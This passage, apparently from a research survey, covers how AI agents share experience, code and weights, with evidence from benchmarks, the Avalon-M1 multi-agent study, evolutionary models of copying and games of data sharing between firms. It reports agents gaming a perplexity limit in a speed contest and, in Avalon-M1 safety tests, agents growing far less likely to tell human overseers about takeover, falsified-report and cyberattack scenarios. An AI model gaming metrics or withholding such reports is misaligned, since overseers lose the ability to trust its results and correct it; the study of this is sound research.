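The comparison on SWE-bench Verified is fairer than most, because both methods produced the same number of agents with the same language models. The computation wasn't quite equal, since the sharing method reads two agents' records and the other reads only one. Weng and colleagues also give only one final result for each method, and because later agents build on earlier ones, luck early in a run could affect everything that follows.

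Agents that copy the improved code may not get its full benefit if they run a different model. On SWE-bench Verified, the code raised the score of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the final rounds, from 36.0% to 71.0%. It raised the score of agents running GPT-5.1 from 23.0% to 31.5%, about a quarter as many points. It also helped GPT-5.1 less on Polyglot.

### Open collaborations

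Anyone with a suitable agent can join some of the newest groups. One of them grew out of autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent makes one change to the training code and runs a short experiment. If the trained model is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it returns to the best version so far. WPP's *Autoresearch* describes one agent that ran 70 experiments overnight and cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11.26%.

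Austin Baggio's autoresearch@home links many agents that run on volunteers' graphics processors. According to *Autoresearch_at_home* (austinbaggio, 2026), the agents publish their results, including failures, to a shared memory. When one agent beats the best result so far, its version becomes the baseline for the others. Baggio says agents can also avoid duplicate work by reading about earlier experiments.

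Baggio's launch post says the project aims to prove that agents work better when they can build on one another's findings, but it gives no results. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* appears to give the project's totals, but it is a secondhand summary and hard to confirm. At the pace of WPP's agent, 2,300 experiments would take one agent about 33 nights. A fair test would compare the group with a single agent given that long, or with 81 agents that run the same number of experiments without seeing each other's results.

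If thousands of experiments use the same validation data, some changes will score well partly by chance, and making the best result everyone's baseline favours those changes. Rerunning the winning code can reveal random variation between runs, but fresh data is needed to check whether a change helps only on the validation data.

Hugging Face and Google's Gemma team organised a collaboration to make the Gemma 4 E4B language model produce text faster. Over six days, more than 100 agents exchanged over 1,300 messages and submitted almost 500 solutions. They shared results, code and other files through a common storage area, and people could follow the work and message the agents. The model's speed rose from about 100 tokens per second to 491.8, nearly a fivefold gain.

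The fastest version was a much worse model. To qualify, an entry had to keep the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a reference text, below a set limit. Some agents stayed under the limit while removing layers and part of the vocabulary. The winning entry lost 15 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 40 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Other agents noticed that competitors were gaming the measure, asked for stricter checks and made only changes that preserved quality. Their best version reached 315 tokens per second, about three times the original speed.

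A threefold speed increase in six days is a useful result, but there was no comparison group of agents working separately. It also isn't clear that the group made good use of having many agents, since they soon settled on a few approaches, a problem covered in the next section.

### Avalon-M1: a group with proper controls

Even the largest groups of agents often have no baseline for comparison. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) note in *Avalon-M1* that around 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that nobody tried the problem with a single agent. Their own experiments include two baselines, a single agent with extra computation and multiple agents that don't communicate.

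Avalon-M1-Mini is a language model with 120 billion weights that can run as a group of agents, in which one acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. They post on a message board, work on shared files and can read one another's full records. During training, every agent received the same reward, which depended on what the group achieved within a time limit.

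Zarov and colleagues ran each of 14 tests in four ways: one agent worked normally; one agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the group of eight specialists; eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose one of their answers; or the full group worked together. The table gives the results for four of the tests and the average of all 14, in per cent.

| Test | One agent | One agent, extra thinking | Eight separate agents | Group with up to eight specialists |
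|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Searching for facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Average of 14 tests | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.3 |

The group looks clearly better than one agent working normally, especially on proofs. But on the 11 tests where the group did better, a single agent recovered about four fifths of the gain through extra thinking. Including the three tests where the group did worse raises that fraction to about nine tenths. The group's average was also less than one point above that of the eight separate agents.

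The effect of sharing varied by task. Sharing helped most on JobBench, where agents could divide the work and combine the parts. Separate agents did better at searching for facts, probably because one of eight attempts often finds the answer and the selector can recognise it. The full group did worse than a single agent on two of the three coding tests (one of them outside the 14).

The group's main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent with extra thinking and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. A proof problem took the group 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 minutes for the single agent. These times are calculated by assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens per second, so they leave out delays from busy servers. The single agent also had to match the group's token count before handing in its answer, though it might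 sometimes have been ready earlier.

Nine agents are less than nine times as fast as one because some work has to wait for other work. On most of the tests, between 26% and 50% of the group's tokens were on the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order. If a third of the tokens are on that chain, the group can write the same number of tokens at most three times as fast as one agent.

Larger groups also spend more of their time coordinating. On long tasks during training, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. In a separate test of research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, groups with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes and finished slightly ahead, scoring 19.2% and 19.8% against 18.5%. The group with eight scored 18.1%.

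Agents may also need training before they can work together well. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same arrangement, each did worse as a group than as a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, though this may be because the tools were unfamiliar to the models. It is also unknown whether training Avalon-M1-Mini as a group made it more capable than training it alone would have, because they lacked the resources for a single-agent training run with the same amount of computation.

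### Fewer reports to human overseers

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents stayed safe as they learned to work together. They ran ten versions of the model, saved between training steps 50 and 200, through three simulated scenarios, 30 times each. In one, a group of eight agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, engineers came under pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents urged the group to join a cyberattack in order to pass an evaluation.

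The agents nearly always refused to do harm. None took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage. But in two of the three scenarios, the agents became much less likely to tell a human what was going on.

| Scenario and measure | Step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control: runs with a report to the inspector-general | 100% | at most 7% from step 100 |
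| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |
| Falsified report: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |

The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% or more of runs up to step 180, but this fell to 70% by step 200.

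Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the group. Their experiments do not isolate the cause, so it would be premature to blame the shared weights or the shared reward. They did not train a similar model alone to see whether its reporting also declined, and they cite other research that found that single agents reported less when tasks were more complex or offered more alternatives to reporting.

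Having multiple agents didn't provide much protection. If eight agents each had an independent 30% chance of reporting, at least one would report in 94% of runs. But agents with the same weights and similar information are likely to make the same choice, so a group of eight may be little more likely to report than a single agent.

### The evidence for experience, code and weights

The best evidence on shared experience comes from SAPO, which shows that small models can learn more from a mixture of their own and borrowed rollouts than from their own alone. The filtering makes the size of this gain uncertain. The benefit may also shrink as models improve, as it did for the stronger model in the open demonstration. A 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues, cited by Zarov and colleagues, also found that coordination helped less when the single agent was stronger. It covered 260 set-ups with equal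 tools and computation. Sharing written reports between laboratories has so far added very little.

The case for sharing code is stronger. Weng and colleagues found a gain of 14.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified with an equal number of agents, and they could trace useful tools from one agent to another. Other groups would need to replicate the experiment before anyone could rely on the exact figure. The open collaborations show that many agents will build on shared code, but not how much of the progress depended on sharing.

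Sharing weights clearly works for spreading separate skills, as SKILL did with its 102 tasks. There is much less evidence that it helps a group get better at one common task. Merging models from unrelated developers often gains only a point or two over the base model. Avalon-M1's agents had the same weights from the start, so its results concern what agents gain by working together. None of these experiments measures how much a group gains when one agent trains better weights and the others adopt them.

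## Why copying the best model can slow a group down

When one agent trains better weights and all the others adopt them, the group's average score rises at once. But the others also abandon their own models, one of which might have overtaken the best model with a few more weeks of work. Researchers call the use of known solutions exploitation and the search for new ones exploration. Some copying helps, because most agents would have poor models if they only explored, but the group stops improving if all of them only exploit.

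Copying can upset this balance even when every agent acts sensibly. It can leave too few agents doing research and lead those that still do to search in the same place.

### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that natural selection can give a species the ability to learn from others without leaving the species better off, contrary to what many anthropologists had assumed. His model uses an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Each snerdwump either works out for itself, at some loss of fitness, how to behave in its current surroundings, or copies a random member of the previous generation.

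Companies with software to repair could face the same choice. Suppose a working repair model is worth b = 10 to a company each year, and one that doesn't work is worth nothing. A learner trains its own model on current software. This training always succeeds and costs c = 3, so the learner earns b − c = 7. A copier pays nothing and takes the model that another company, picked at random, used the year before. Each year, with probability u = 0.1, software changes so much that all older models stop working.

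A copier benefits only if the company it copied had a working model and software hasn't changed since. If q is the share of companies with a working model, averaged over many years, a copier earns b(1 − u)q on average. To find q, let p be the share of companies that copy. The learners, who make up 1 − p of the group, all have working models, and a copier has one with probability (1 − u)q. Therefore

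q = (1 − p) + p(1 − u)q

q = (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − u))

In the version Rogers analysed, old behaviour has an even chance of still being right after a disturbance, and wrong behaviour does active harm. These differences cancel out, so the payoffs are the same.

| Share of companies that copy | Share with a working model | A copier earns | A learner earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
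| 25% | 97% | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 47% | 92% | 8.3 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 74% | 78% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 53% | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

When hardly any companies copy, copying earns a company 9 and learning earns it 7, so companies switch to copying. Each switch leaves fewer companies with models that suit current software, so copying earns less. Switching stops when 0.9q = 0.7, with q at about 0.78 and p at about 0.74. Every company then earns 7, the same as if nobody could copy.

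Moderate copying helps the group, and average earnings peak when about 47% of companies copy. But at that point a learner can still raise its own earnings from 7 to about 8.3 by becoming a copier. Other copiers then earn less, because they are less likely to pick a working model. Even if software changed more slowly, with u at 0.01, about 98% of companies would end up copying, and they would still earn 7.

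Sharing AI models can still help a group. Rogers lists several things his model leaves out that could make copying beneficial. For example, snerdwumps don't prefer successful individuals when they choose whom to copy, and they never improve what they have copied. A company can pick a good published model and improve it by fine-tuning, so its knowledge can build up instead of going out of date.

Companies still have an incentive to leave the training to others. Suppose copiers could always find a company whose model worked last year. As long as one company kept training, each copier would earn 9, no matter how many copiers there were. Every company would prefer that some other company do the training, and if none did, the next change would leave them all with broken models.

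### Copiers that check what they copy

A copier can also test its copy and do its own research if the copy fails. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed this strategy as a solution to the paradox. If every company in the example used it, they would all end each year with a working model, so there would always be one to copy. Nine times out of ten the copy would still work and the company would earn 10. Otherwise it would pay 3 to train its own model and be left with 7. The average is 9.7, so the strategy beats pure learning as long as testing costs less than 2.7.

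Enquist and colleagues also allowed for learners that fail and copies that contain mistakes. Critical learning always beat pure copying and usually beat pure learning. Once everyone uses critical learning, no other strategy can displace it unless copies are very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying takes far more resources than learning. The last condition is unlikely to apply to AI models, since copying one takes almost no resources, but the other two could.

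Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) later found exceptions in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, which simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. In some runs, individuals could copy only their eight neighbours. Pure copying sometimes spread even though it pushed average fitness below that of a population that never copied, a worse outcome than Rogers' break-even result. Critical learners could prevent this, and so could individuals that tried learning for themselves first and copied only if that failed. But under some conditions pure copiers outcompeted both.

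Critical learning also depends on noticing that a copy has failed. If the tests in the example missed half of the broken models, the average would be about 8.8, still well above 7. If they missed all of them, critical learners would be no different from pure copiers. Even a company with perfect tests of whether a model works wouldn't learn from them that a much better one was possible.

### How a good solution can block a better one

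Suppose a training recipe has three settings, each either 0 or 1. The recipe 000 scores 5 and the recipe 111 scores 10. Any recipe with one 1 scores 4, and any recipe with two 1s scores 3. An agent at 000 that changes one setting at a time and keeps only improvements will get stuck there, because changing any one setting lowers the score. The recipe 000 is a local optimum, and researchers call a problem with many local optima a rugged landscape.

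An agent at 011 scores only 3, but it is one change away from 111, which scores 10. If it sees another agent at 000 scoring 5 and copies it, it gains two points but is now stuck at 000 as well. Copying is sensible given what the agent knows, but the group loses its best chance of finding 111.

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated groups working on complex problems, in which less successful agents copied more successful ones. They compared a network in which every agent could see all the others with one in which each could see only its near neighbours. The well-connected group was ahead early on because good solutions reached everyone quickly. The poorly connected group did better in the long run because different parts of it kept working on different solutions for longer.

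### Experiments with people

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which people did not behave like these simulated agents. In each experiment, 16 people worked on a complex problem and saw one another's solutions through one of several networks. Sharing improved the average result compared with working alone, as expected. Groups also did better in networks that spread information quickly, even though the problem had features that researchers thought would favour slow networks.

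Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partly connected groups outperformed fully connected ones. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) cites this result alongside others in which slower spread led to more exploration and better solutions. Such a result can also be expected when good solutions combine parts of earlier ones, because a group whose members have all copied the same solution has nothing left to combine.

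*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the experiment closest to sharing AI models. In it, 180 people with training in statistics built predictive models, for example of a large company's weekly sales. For the sales task, participants chose which of 14 variables to include, giving 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's entire model.

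In each of the eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting models. In one group, everyone was connected to everyone else, while in the other, members formed a ring and each was connected to the four nearest. Every member saw a leader board of four other models, so those in the fully connected group saw the group's best four but had no more to read than those in the ring.

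After the first round, the average model in the well-connected groups was 69% better than the ring's. By the end, the ring had both a better average model and a better top model in all eight trials. Its top model was 20% better on average, and in four trials it was the best possible model, which no well-connected group found. If the type of network made no difference, the chance of one type doing better in all eight trials would be about 1 in 128.

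Members of the ring tried changes to a wider variety of models than people in the well-connected groups, who mostly tried changes to the same few. People in both types of group chose to explore equally often, so more frequent exploration doesn't explain why the ring did better.

The experiment's design favours this outcome, because the software restored the previous version whenever a change made a participant's model worse. Nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach a better model. Brackbill and Centola chose this rule because the theory they were testing assumes that people only accept improvements. They report that simulations with occasional backward steps gave similar results, but the experiment itself only shows what happens when people have to search this way, not that they would choose to.

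### What could reconcile the results

Whether copying slows a group down may depend on how agents choose what to copy. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated 100 agents working on a problem with 15 interacting choices. Each agent looked at a few others and picked either the best solution among them or the most common one. The agent adopted that solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one of its own choices.

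On rugged problems, slow networks did better than fast ones when agents copied the best solution, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution, as Mason and Watts had found. A new solution isn't common at first, so it spreads slowly when agents copy the most common one, and they have time to keep searching. A fast network then helps good solutions spread before they are lost. In all ten networks tested, copying the most common solution among only three other agents gave better long-run results than copying the best one.

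The explanation fits what Mason and Watts observed, since their participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of the people they could see were using. But Barkoczi and Galesic can't be sure which rules the participants followed. Barkoczi and Galesic also found that these effects matter little on a problem with no local optima, where every group eventually reaches the best solution and groups that copy the best get there fastest.

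How agents help one another could matter too. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated 16 agents with different skills that could either copy a better neighbour's solution or collaborate with their neighbours. An agent that collaborated kept its own solution and learned which next steps its neighbours could see from there. Agents that mostly copied did better in a line, where each had at most two neighbours, than when every agent was connected to every other, and the reverse was true when they mostly collaborated.

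On the rugged problem, groups that only copied found a worse best solution than the same agents working alone, but their average solution was better. *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) describes the same tradeoff in people who influence one another while solving problems. A study can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same groups depending on whether it reports the best score or the average. The best model matters to a laboratory that needs a single breakthrough, while the average matters more to a hundred companies repairing their own software.

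Akçakır and colleagues suggest that agents in a well-connected group collaborate first and copy later, so that the group searches widely and everyone then benefits from what it finds. Adopting another agent's weights is copying in their sense, while asking another agent how to improve one's own model is closer to collaboration.

The effect of close contact also depends on whether the group is short of facts or ideas. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, tested networks of 16 people and found that members of tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories about it. Agents diagnosing a software fault might therefore do well to stay in close contact while they gather evidence, then separate while they work out the cause.

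The deadline also matters. If Brackbill and Centola had stopped their competitions after one round, they would have concluded that the well-connected groups were much better.

### Archives that keep weaker agents

Some open groups of AI agents copy much as Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents did. In autoresearch@home, the best result so far becomes everyone's baseline. The agents that sped up the Gemma model also soon settled on a few approaches, though their quick progress may have justified agreeing so early. The same tradeoff may also appear in SAPO, where agents that borrowed most of their questions did worse than those that borrowed half, but weak contributions to the pool could also explain that.

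An archive lets a group adopt its best solution without losing the others. In the code-sharing system built by Weng and colleagues, a new agent that works can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench Verified, an initial check removed agents that couldn't run or that solved none of ten tasks.

The system ranks agents in the archive by score times the square root of novelty, so it does not always pick the highest scorers. If it did, the archive would be of little use. For example, an agent that solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while an agent that solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the weaker agent ranks first. The square root limits the preference for novelty, because an agent with half the score needs four times the novelty to rank equally.

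Two other features of the system should help preserve variety. Only two agents share their records in each round, so a discovery can't reach the whole archive at once. Each agent also uses those records to edit its own code, which is closer to collaboration than copying.

The agents that shared did much better than those that couldn't, but this doesn't show that the archive was responsible. The comparison system also let its agents branch in different directions, and the main difference was that it kept the branches separate. To measure what the archive contributes, Weng and colleagues would need a third group that shared records in the same way but always chose the two highest scorers as parents.

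The sharing agents improved fastest in the middle and later rounds, and Weng and colleagues think this may be because the archive had by then collected enough different ideas to combine. However, the agents also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-thirds of the way through the rounds on SWE-bench Verified and halfway through on the other test. The stronger model could explain some of the late acceleration, but it can't easily explain the final gap between the sharing agents and the comparison system, which made the same switch.

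There is also some evidence that AI agents can learn when to copy. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 experiment by Ha and Jeong with programs that learned by trial and error. Without being instructed to, the programs learned to copy, to pay attention to common or successful solutions, and to balance copying against their own search. Ferrarotti and colleagues caution that agents built on language models differ because they start with a great deal of knowledge. If they all share the same knowledge, they may have the same ideas, and keeping them apart would preserve less variety than it does among people.

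These experiments with AI agents don't show what happens when agents repeatedly adopt one another's weights. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same base model and the same amount of computation. After each round of training, all agents in one group would adopt the best weights, while those in another would choose only among a few neighbours' weights. A third group would keep an archive, and a fourth would share nothing. Researchers would have to run the test long enough for a slow group to catch up, and report both the best and average performance in each group.

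The main expense of keeping an archive of weights would be the computation spent on improving models that are currently worse than the best, most of which will probably never overtake it. Sixty models with 70 billion weights each would take up about 8.4 terabytes, and storing them would cost very little compared with training even one.

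## When it is in a competitor's interest to share

The archive and the sharing groups described in the last two sections work best when agents want the group to succeed. Companies that compete for customers also have to consider what a rival will do with what they share. A company that gives away its repair model still has it, but may lose customers to rivals that copied it.

### Two rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, both sell software repair. Each earns *a* times the quality of its own model minus *s* times the quality of its rival's. Each has found an improvement that would raise the quality of the other's model by *g*. The table gives the change in A's earnings when *a* = 1, *s* = 0.4 and *g* = 10.

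| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | (a − s)g = 6 | −sg = −4 |
| A withholds | ag = 10 | 0 |

If both share, each gains 6. But whatever B does, A gains 4 more by withholding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold, and neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) uses to show why rational participants may not cooperate even when cooperation looks best for them.

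A contract that forces both companies to hand over their improvements would solve the problem. Without one, they may still share if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose every round brings new improvements of the same size, and each company shares until the other withholds, after which it never shares again. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next round's earnings compared with this round's, which is lower if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Sharing for ever is worth

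(a − s)g(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (a − s)g/(1 − δ)

A company that withholds gets *a* once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if (a − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ a, which simplifies to δ ≥ s/a. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 0.4. Withholding is worth 10, while continued sharing is worth 12 at δ = 0.5 and 8.6 at δ = 0.3.

The threshold rises if withholding is hard to detect. If B takes two rounds to notice that A is withholding, A collects *a*g twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ s/a, or δ ≥ 0.63. Sharing also breaks down if both companies know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to share in that round, so neither can lose anything by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even above the threshold, both companies will withhold if each expects the other to.

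A contract doesn't help if the improvements are too unequal. Suppose A's improvement is worth 10 to B, but B's is worth only 3 to A. A would gain 3 and lose 4 from a swap, so it would refuse unless B also paid it something.

If *s* is greater than *a*, even an equal swap leaves both companies worse off. With *s* = 1.2, each loses 2, and sharing isn't worthwhile however patient they are. If the companies are competing only for a fixed number of customers, *s* equals *a* and neither gains from the swap. Mutual sharing pays only if better models also cut costs or bring in business that neither company had.

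### When a common model helps its members

The calculation rests on the assumption that what one company shares will improve the other's model. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) worked out when this is true for agents that care only about their own error and don't compete.

Their example is a group of hospitals that each want to know how well a procedure works on their own patients. A hospital with n records gets an estimate with an expected squared error of μ/n, where μ measures how much results vary between patients at the same hospital. The procedure's true effect also differs between hospitals, with variance σ². If the hospitals average their estimates in proportion to their records and all use the result, hospital j's expected error is

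μ/N + σ²[Σᵢ≠ⱼ nᵢ² + (N − nⱼ)²]/N²

where N is the total number of records. Pooling reduces the noise, since μ/N is smaller than μ/n. But it adds the term with σ², because hospital j now relies partly on patients unlike its own.

For two hospitals with n records each, N is 2n and the bracket is n² + n². The error is therefore μ/(2n) + σ²/2, compared with μ/n for a hospital working alone. Joining is better if

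μ/(2n) + σ²/2 < μ/n, or n < μ/σ²

Donahue and Kleinberg use μ = 10 and σ² = 1, which puts the threshold at 10 records.

| Records per hospital | Error alone | Error with one partner | Error with two partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Hospitals with little data join because their own estimates are mostly noise. Those with plenty of data already have good estimates, and data from other hospitals' patients only makes those estimates less accurate for their own patients.

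Agents with different amounts of data can also disagree about whom to join. Suppose two hospitals have 5 records each and a third has 25. The large hospital would have a slightly lower error with one small partner (0.39) than alone (0.40). But the small hospitals would have a lower error with each other (1.5) than in a group of all three (1.55), because the large hospital's patients would dominate the group's average. The only stable arrangement is for the small hospitals to work together and the large one to work alone.

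Most of this trouble comes from making every hospital use the same model. If each hospital can mix the common model with its own in the best proportions, it always does better by joining than by working alone. For two hospitals with 25 records, the error falls to about 0.34. If each can also choose a separate weight for every other hospital's model, every hospital does best when they all join one group. Donahue and Kleinberg proved these results for estimating averages and for linear regression, which are much simpler tasks than training a language model. To apply the results, a hospital needs at least a rough idea of μ and σ².

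### Data sharing between competitors

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) adds competition and leaves out differences in the kind of data. In its example, two taxi firms use records of past trips to schedule drivers. More data lowers a firm's cost per kilometre, which equals a fixed minimum plus an amount proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the number of records. When β is small, the learning task is hard and costs keep falling for longer as records are added. The parameter γ measures how similar the firms' services are and approaches 1 when customers hardly care which taxi they take.

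If the firms compete by deciding how much service to offer, the condition under which a firm gains from pooling all their data can be rearranged to

2 × (own cost saving) > γ × (rival's cost saving)

This is the two-rival calculation with *a* = 2 and *s* = γ. Since γ is below 1, two firms with equal amounts of data always gain from sharing. Price competition is fiercer, and changes *a* to 2 − γ². With γ = 0.8, *s*/*a* is 0.4 when firms choose quantities and 0.59 when they choose prices.

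Sharing is less likely to benefit both firms when one has more data, because the larger firm saves little and its rival saves a lot. With γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the larger firm gains only if its rival holds at least 39% of their combined data. This threshold falls to 24% if the services are much less alike (γ = 0.2), but only to 37% if the task is harder (β = 0.5), so in this example the similarity of the services matters far more than the difficulty of the task.

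Firms can also share part of their data. When Tsoy and Konstantinov let the two taxi firms bargain, the smaller one always shared everything. By their formula, again with γ = 0.8 and β = 1, a firm with a million trips would give about 1,300 of them to a firm with 100,000 and get all 100,000 in return. The smaller firm still benefits, because a few extra records help it more than many extra records help its larger rival. In simulations with three or four firms, firms formed smaller data-sharing groups when their products were more alike or the task was easier.

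These firms share only if both agree, and neither can take the other's data and then withhold what it promised, so the single-round dilemma doesn't arise. Each firm also knows how much data the other has, faces no legal obstacles and pays nothing for training. Tsoy and Konstantinov offer the result as a way to think about the tradeoff, not as advice to particular firms.

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) shows how *s* could exceed *a*. It considers firms whose robots produce data as they work. Pooling the data makes every firm's robots more productive, so all the firms produce more and the price falls. In the simplest version, where the number of robots is fixed, pooling is profitable only if the industry's total revenue rises. If output rises by 20% and the price drops by 30%, revenue falls by 16% and the firms lose. This happens when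 demand is inelastic, meaning buyers purchase little more when the price falls, as with many necessities.

Tong and Manea also ran simulations in which firms chose how many robots to buy. Pooling was profitable for firms in a market that could absorb more output, but it lost them money in one that couldn't, however many firms took part. Customers pay less, so pooling could still benefit society as a whole in these markets, but Tong and Manea leave that question open.

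*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) considers firms that compete on the quality of their recommendations, with prices fixed. Customers are more likely to visit a firm with a better model, and more likely to buy once there. The paper proposes a contract that improves every firm's success rate by the same factor. Suppose a large firm sells to 30% of its visitors and a small one to 20%, and a firm with a model trained on all their data would sell to 36%. The large firm gets all the data, and the small firm gets just enough to reach 24%. Neither takes visitors from the other, and both sell 20% more.

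Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, which they divided among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the firms had similar amounts of data and the task was hard. These figures are probably too high, because the test counted a sale as lost whenever the model failed to predict the right group of hotels. The test used only customers who had booked a hotel, and some of them would surely have found one anyway.

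A firm might try to cheat by declaring less data than it has, which would weaken its rivals' models more than its own. In the tests, a firm cheating alone could raise its profit by at most 0.04%, and when two firms cheated at once, neither gained more than 1.4%. These small gains are encouraging, but the contract assumes that all data are of the same kind and that firms hand over real records. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that earlier research on federated learning between competitors had not analysed how competition and differences in data act together, so it would be unwise simply to combine these results with Donahue and Kleinberg's.

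### Rivals that corrupt their contributions

A firm that agrees to share can send misleading data, which is worse than holding data back. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models participants who each want an accurate estimate for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. They send their estimates to a server, which returns the average.

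Suppose three firms have estimates of 10, 11 and 12, which average 11. The first firm adds 9 to its estimate and sends 19, so the server returns an average of 14. The other two firms use 14, but the first firm knows it raised the average by 9/3 = 3, so it subtracts 3 and gets the correct average of 11.

The others can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but as long as they give the average any weight, each participant can still hurt its rivals by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium in which everyone's noise stays finite, even if firms care much more about their own accuracy than about harming rivals.

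The proposed remedy is to fine each firm in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average. The server divides each fine equally among the other firms. In the example, the messages 19, 11 and 12 are 5, 3 and 2 away from the average of 14. At a rate of 1 per unit of squared distance, the dishonest firm, which sent 19, pays 25 and receives half of the other firms' fines of 9 and 4, for a net loss of 18.5. If all three are honest, none gains or loses more than 1, and over many rounds the payments cancel out on average.

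With N firms, honesty is an equilibrium if the rate of the fine is above 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. The scheme fails with two firms, however high the rate, because both messages are always equally far from their average and the two fines cancel.

If firms can't pay one another, the server can send a noisier answer to any firm whose message looks suspicious. When Dorner and colleagues corrected an error in earlier versions of the paper, they added the condition that firms must be unable or unwilling to ignore the server's answer completely. Otherwise, a firm that is content with its own data would lose nothing when the server sends it noise, so it could do unlimited damage to the others.

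Dorner and colleagues also tested the fines in federated training of two neural networks, one that recognised handwriting and one that classified tweets. One group of participants could add random noise to its updates, and when the fine was large enough, the group did best by adding almost none. They didn't test more targeted sabotage, such as a backdoor, which might barely move an update away from the average.

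### Free-riding

Participants who don't want to harm one another may still leave data collection to others. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, studied agents that pay for each piece of data they collect and want an accurate model, but don't care how accurate anyone else's is.

Suppose two makers of self-driving cars each value successive batches of driving data at 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Each batch costs 1 for maker A to collect and 2 for maker B. Working alone, A collects four batches and B collects three, since each stops when the next batch is worth less than it costs. If a law requires them to pool all their data, A still collects four. B already has A's four batches, and a fifth would be worth only 0.5 to it, so it collects none. The total falls from seven batches to four, and A's model is no better than before.

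Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if everyone receives a model trained on all the data, only the agent with the lowest costs collects any, and it collects as much as it would have alone. A task too expensive for any single agent therefore remains undone, although sharing the cost of such tasks is a main reason to collaborate.

They propose to make the quality of the model that each agent receives depend on what it contributes:

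1. An agent that contributes no more than it would have collected for itself gets a model trained only on its own data.
2. For each further piece of data, the server improves the agent's model by slightly more than the data cost to collect.
3. The improvement continues until the agent has the best model that everyone's data can produce.

Every agent then does best by contributing up to the limit, so the server gives every agent the full model. In one worked example with three or more equal agents, each contributes at least 1.5 times as much data as it would collect alone. This rises to about three times as much when there are very many agents.

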